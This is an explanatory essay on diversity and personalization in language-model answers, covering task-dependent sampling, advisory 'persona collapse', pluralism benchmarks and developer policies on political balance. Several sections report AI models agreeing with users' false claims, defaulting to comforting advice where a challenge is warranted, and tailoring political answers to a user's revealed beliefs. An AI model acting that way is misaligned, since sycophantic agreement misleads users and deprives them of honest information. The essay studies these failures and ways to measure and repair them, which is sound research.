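A model that varies its answers at random and has no stored information about the user cannot stereotype them from a profile or use their history to flatter them, but it can still agree with a false claim in their message. Even without personalization, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from people who seemed open to it.

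Random variety can help or harm, depending on how users see the answers. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with a claim 30% of the time. If it shows four independent answers side by side, there is a 99% chance that at least one will challenge the claim. But a user who keeps asking until the model agrees has a 76% chance of succeeding within four tries.

Variety has a clearer advantage over stereotyping, because random omissions do not keep affecting the same people. If a model leaves out a useful suggestion half the time at random, someone who asks ten times will almost certainly see it. But a woman over 60 may never see it, however often she asks, if the model leaves it out because of her age and sex.

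Adding randomness to a personalized model mostly reduces these harms without eliminating them. Wang, Wu and colleagues sampled each personalized answer 20 times at a temperature of 0.8, and the narrowing persisted. A developer could go further and remove the profile from a random half of requests. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, this would reduce the average increase in inappropriate agreement from 7 points to 3.5. It would also halve the benefit of personalization, including on requests where the profile does no harm. Removing the profile only when an answer depends on facts the user may have wrong would preserve more of that benefit, but the system would have to recognize those requests.

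## Which design suits which kind of request

A system that varies its answers also has to recognize which requests call for variety. It should give the same answer whenever someone asks for the capital of France, but a new joke when someone asks for a second one.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, argue that what counts as a different answer depends on the task. Their standard, *functional diversity*, counts two answers as different only if someone who had read one would not find the other redundant. Two solutions that reach the same result by different methods can meet this standard, but two stories that differ only in their characters' names do not.

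In their method, *task-anchored sampling*, a model first assigns the request to one of eight categories and then receives an instruction explaining what kind of difference to aim for. For a mathematics problem, it should change the method but keep the result, and for a story, it should change elements such as genre, tone and point of view. The researchers tested this on 300 requests with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with sampling five answers independently and with asking for five "different" responses without further explanation.

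The table shows how many of GPT-4o's five answers were functionally different, on average.

| Kind of request | What makes two answers different | Independent samples | General instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Nothing should | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Several correct answers | Another correct answer | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| A random choice | Another option | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
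| A problem with one solution | Another method | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| An encyclopedia question | Another factual perspective | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Creative writing | Another plot, genre or tone | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Advice or opinion | Another point of view | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The eighth category covers design problems with many good solutions, such as planning a comfortable room that uses little energy. The researchers found no suitable test requests for it.

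With independent sampling, GPT-4o's answers varied more for questions with one correct answer than for requests for stories or advice. Gemini showed the same pattern, while Claude's answers varied little in all three categories. A developer who raised output diversity for every kind of request would therefore add errors along with useful alternatives.

Language models judged which answers differed. Two of the researchers agreed with them on 79% of a sample, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. Sorting requests automatically is less certain. All three models chose the same category for 79% of requests, and the experiment used the majority's choice, so it didn't test how well a single model would sort them.

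### Questions of fact

When a question has one correct answer, at most one of several different answers can be right, so Dhingra treats variation in factual answers as error, though different wordings are harmless. Variation is still a useful warning, because a model that gives three dates for one event has probably not learned the date. Most people miss this warning because they ask only once.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Many of the one-answer questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard for leading models. GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly with independent samples and 42% with the specific instruction, a difference that may be due to chance. The instruction told the model to keep its answer the same, so it mostly repeated one guess. A wrong answer that never changes can look more trustworthy than one that varies. A good factual default is therefore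 stable and states how sure the model is, as Paul Christiano wanted a model to do with a claim it thinks 80% likely.

Input sensitivity is useful when the question leaves out something that affects the answer. Dhingra's example is "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" The answer is Joe Biden before noon on January 20 and Donald Trump afterwards. If the context shows which date the user means, the model can give one name. Otherwise it can give both with their dates, which is better than picking one at random.

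Some requests with checkable answers call for output diversity. If someone asks for one Spanish-speaking country, always answering "Mexico" does no harm, but a teacher who sends the request ten times for a quiz needs other countries too. When someone asks for a die roll, the probabilities also matter, and each face should come up one time in six.

More variety isn't always better, even when a user asks for random choices. With either instruction, GPT-4o gave five different options out of five for such requests, but five rolls of a fair die are all different only 9% of the time (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 / 6⁵). A model that can see its earlier rolls and avoids repeating them isn't simulating a fair die. These requests need independent draws, ideally from a random number generator.

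Many requests mix facts with choices. Dhingra imagines someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. Everyone should get the same verified facts about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses, but the answer should also include a range of treatments. Which treatments are suitable depends on the user's circumstances, so the answer needs to take those into account.

### Creative work

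Creative requests call for output diversity, which means different answers to the same input. Someone who asks for a riddle twice wants two different riddles, and a thousand people who ask for a poem are better off if they don't all get the same one. But independent samples provide little of this diversity. GPT-4o's five answers contained about one and a half different stories or poems, compared with nearly four when the model was told what to vary.

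Developers might hesitate to use such instructions because many studies have found that more varied responses are worse. Jain and colleagues argue that this trade-off partly reflects poor measurement. Studies often count different words as diversity and measure quality with a reward model, which applies the same standard to a poem and a proof. They instead counted functional differences. To measure quality, they had a language model write three to five yes-or-no questions for each request, such as whether a love poem has the four lines the user asked for, and grade the responses from 1 to 5.

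The table compares GPT-4o's independent samples with the answers it wrote under the specific instruction.

| Kind of request | Reward model: independent | Reward model: instructed | Checklist: independent | Checklist: instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0.89 | 0.10 | 4.61 | 4.30 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.13 | −0.74 | 4.76 | 4.05 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.18 | −1.10 | 4.73 | 3.61 |

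After the instruction, creative writing scores much lower on the reward model but still "good" or better on the checklist, though the two scales are not directly comparable. With Claude and Gemini, its checklist scores didn't fall, even though the number of different pieces about doubled. This makes the argument about measurement convincing for creative work.

The case for output diversity is weaker for encyclopedia questions and requests for advice. Jain and colleagues call the remaining trade-off negligible, but they base this on an average across kinds of request. Checklist scores for encyclopedia questions fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points in all three models, and scores for advice fell by 0.3 to 0.7. An answer about Isaac Newton that takes one unusual perspective may leave out the laws of motion, which most readers would expect.

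Part of the drop may come from the experiment's design. All five instructed answers shared a limit of 1,024 tokens, while each independent sample could use the full limit. In another version of the method, the model wrote each new answer separately, with the earlier ones in its context. GPT-4o's encyclopedia answers then scored 4.52, close to the original 4.73, but its advice still scored only 4.11.

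A set of varied poems helps a user who reads them all, but it doesn't add variety across users if the system always shows each user the first poem in the set. Jain and colleagues suggest that the system could sample from the set instead. If the same four kinds of poem came up every time and the system picked one at random, two users would get the same kind a quarter of the time.

### Consistency within a conversation

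Creative work also reaches a stage where random variation is a nuisance. A novelist who has spent an hour on a gloomy detective doesn't want the character to turn cheerful by chance in the next chapter. Dhingra describes two levels of open-ended dialogue. Conversations should differ between users depending on their intent, preferences and history, but answers within a conversation should stay consistent with the preferences its user has established.

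In terms of the entropy identity, consistency with a person's preferences requires high I(Y;U) and low H(Y|U), which is the input-sensitivity design. The output can still be new each time, since a person who likes dark comedy doesn't want to hear the same joke twice.

A model can also use output diversity first and input sensitivity later in the same conversation. Suppose it knows nothing about a new user and picks the tone of a story at random, so different users may get different tones. That choice is then part of the context, and the model can follow it in later chapters. If the user starts a new chat with memory off, the model no longer has the earlier text and may pick another tone.

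### Personal advice

Some people who ask for advice want ideas. Someone looking for a Mother's Day present, like someone asking for creative work, benefits from seeing several suggestions. Others describe a painful situation and need a response that suits it. Choosing randomly between comfort and criticism would treat two people in the same situation differently for no reason.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied whether models vary their approach with the situation. They scored advice on two dimensions. One runs from challenging to soothing. The other measures whether the advice helps people face reality and make their own choices. Together, these give five "advisory personas":

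- The Healer comforts people and helps them think for themselves.
- The Stoic challenges people directly and constructively.
- The Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- The Enabler comforts people by accepting unsupported claims or bypassing their judgement.
- The Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

The researchers took 1,280 situations from Reddit forums, covering 14 contexts, and compared highly rated human replies with answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A separate judge model assigned each reply to a persona. It classified 91.3–99.8% of the three models' replies as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The models' share was still higher with a different judge, though the size of the gap changed.

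Kumar and colleagues summarised the mix of personas as an effective number, which is 5 if all five are equally common and 1 if only one appears. It was 3.87 for people (1.95 bits of entropy) and 1.01–1.45 for the models (at most 0.54 bits). The variety that comes from the situation cannot exceed the total variety, so the models' approach can have depended only slightly on the situation.

The human figure doesn't prove the opposite, because some of the variety comes from which people happened to answer. But the mix of personas did change systematically between contexts. The researchers did not treat the human replies as correct answers, because the replies were not always good and forum members may reward cruel or entertaining ones.

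### Teaching a model when to challenge

Kumar and colleagues compared copies of Olmo 3 from successive training stages to find the source of the narrow default. In the seven-billion-parameter version, the share of Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 74.0% in the finished one.

Repeated sampling didn't provide the missing approaches. The researchers drew six replies from the finished model for each situation and checked whether at least one took a suitable, constructive approach. At least one did in 97.2% of the situations that called for support, but in only 7.9% of those that called for a challenge, where a user who asked for more versions would mostly have received more comfort.

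Training the model to imitate the human replies restored variety, raising the effective number of personas from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40. But where the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57–68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. When 178 people with experience of giving advice compared the answers, they ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when asked which answer would help more in the long run. A developer who measured only the variety of personas would have missed both problems.

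The more successful repair separated the approach from the wording:

1. A model reconstructed a possible rationale for each human reply. The original Olmo model used it as guidance to write its own replies, and also wrote some without guidance.
2. The researchers selected the reply whose approach was closest to the human one and trained Olmo to produce it from the situation alone.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded tone, understanding, truthfulness, brevity and avoidance of harm, without reference to the human reply.

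The repaired model constructively challenged people in 51.0% of the situations where a judge thought a challenge was warranted and in 6.4% of those where the judge did not. The imitation models challenged people about as often as the repaired model when it was warranted, but roughly twice as often when it was not.

In a second study, 159 people compared the repaired model with the original. They ranked the repaired model higher for expected long-term help 56.3% of the time. The two were about even on what the person asking would want right now. Raters also thought the repaired model was slightly more likely to do harm (by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale), although the AI judges had predicted less harm. The raters were judging advice for strangers, so the study doesn't show whether the advice improved anyone's life.

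The original model seems to have had much of the information it needed. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it replied, and the classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge. The model's own replies matched the target in 5% of those situations. This suggests that the model has trouble turning the information into an answer, though it doesn't prove that the model could have used it.

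The study tests sensitivity to the situation, not to the user. Two people who write the same post get the same treatment, even if one wants bluntness and the other is easily hurt. A sensible extension would let users' preferences affect the first dimension, how soothing the reply is, but not the second. A model could then gently tell a sensitive person that they owe their sister an apology. If the preference for comfort also determined whether the model mentioned the apology, the model would change from a Healer to an Enabler.

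### Gathering several views into one answer

When asked a contested moral or political question, a model can cover several views in one answer, give the view that matches the user, or sample one view in proportion to how many people hold it.

Post-training seems to push models towards the first. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor answers and combining the rest into longer ones. They asked Llama 2's base and chat versions 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, five times each, and GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and often switched between them across samples. The chat model gave many more "both" answers and was much more consistent. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

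Lake and colleagues also used a separate set of 50 open-ended questions to look for useful content that the chat model had lost. When a base model's answer contained something missing from the chat model's answer, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer as unhelpful. They conclude that alignment reduces distributional pluralism but increases Overton pluralism.

Tests that count differences between samples can miss this gain, but the gain applies only to requests where one response can include several answers. A request for a café name doesn't qualify, because a model can't merge ten names into one. The experiments also used a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 may undervalue the views that post-training removes. Answering "both" isn't always better either, as with the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, which was one of those tested.

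### How much of the range an answer covers

An answer that gives both sides may still leave out many views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on politics and values. Each participant considered three of the questions. For each one, they wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views.

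An answer covers a group's view if the group rates it at least 4 out of 5 on average. The score for a question is the share of groups covered, and a model's overall score is the average across questions. On gun control, for example, there were six groups, so an answer that covered only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a 5% group with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score about 0.66 under a second version that weights each group by its size.

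The models averaged 0.39. Covering exactly one group on every question would have scored 0.169, so there were roughly six groups per question. The models therefore covered a little more than two groups out of six, about as many as an answer that presents two sides would cover.

The average on the weighted version was 0.48. A model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, and only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3, scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them even when they share a view, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

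The unweighted score rose to 0.687 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it, so other models covered much of what each one left out. This supports the proposal by Sorensen and colleagues to merge many samples into one answer.

Merging requires a model to recognize which views are distinct. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arguments on 100 controversial topics. Models tended to count too many viewpoints in a mixed text, and they misread passages that concede a point to the other side. An overview by such a model might list one position twice and misrepresent another.

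Training can help a model cover more views, but a single answer can fit only a limited number. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports one test of a small Qwen model. On questions with five perspectives, the model scored 23.2 when explicitly instructed to cover several views and 41.3 after training. On questions with ten, its score rose from 14.4 to 24.0.

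### A matched view or a random one

Matching the user's view would make nearly everyone feel represented, but it would mostly tell them what they already think. On the gun control question, users would see only their own view out of the six. The case for matching is much stronger when the user asks for it. Someone writing a speech for a debate needs the best arguments for one side, and someone who asks what their church teaches about divorce wants that church's teaching rather than a survey of world religions.

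Without such a request, information about the user's opinions can make the answer worse. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions. The models covered fewer of those claims when the input revealed the user's belief, which is a form of sycophancy.

Sampling in proportion also gives each reader one view out of six. On gun control, 61% of answers would give the majority view, and the share would be the same for readers who already hold it. The lottery argument for sampling is weaker here because it depends on scarcity, which largely disappears when one answer has room for several views.

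Proportional sampling keeps its advantages when the answer has to be a single choice, or when a researcher wants to simulate a population. Stance targets set across many prompts could also help with answers that lean one way without stating a view, such as a suggestion about how to split housework.

If everyone gets the same overview, no reader sees the views it omits, and the view it presents first may gain an advantage with all of them. Randomly varying the order of the views and the choice of minor ones would spread these effects across different views. A small amount of output diversity is therefore useful even where the basic answer should stay the same.

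### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for balance by default. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the aim as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two rules from the company's Model Spec. Models should assume an objective point of view, and they should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both rules have "user-level" authority, so a user's instructions can override them.

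Under the 2025 Spec, personalization may not override anything above the "guideline" level, including user-level rules. A user can therefore ask ChatGPT for a conservative's case against a tax, but a stored memory that the user is conservative should not tilt an answer about whether the tax is a good idea.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29 it published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganizes the guidance around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent. Another, human agency, includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories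 should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

These two aims can conflict on contested questions. A memory of someone's politics helps predict which answer they would like, but they may need to see other views to choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new spec similar in substance to the old one, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

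Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for its model, Claude, and intends all its other guidance to be consistent with it. It gives more specific guidance on politics in a list of character traits that it has trained into its models since early 2024. These include discussing political topics as objectively and fairly as possible, and avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic also promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers.

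Fortune (2025) reports that Claude's standing instructions also told it not to volunteer political opinions and to describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people who hold a view would recognize the description as their own. Both companies thus set a balanced default, allow some steering on request, and restrict political manipulation. Anthropic's traits rule out rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, and OpenAI's Spec forbids helping with targeted manipulation of them.

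The developers' tests of balance may miss much of what Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, but a model can treat two sides equally and omit four other views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted. The correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, so it could easily be due to chance. It is still worth checking with more models, because a developer who optimized for perceived neutrality might otherwise train models to leave views out.
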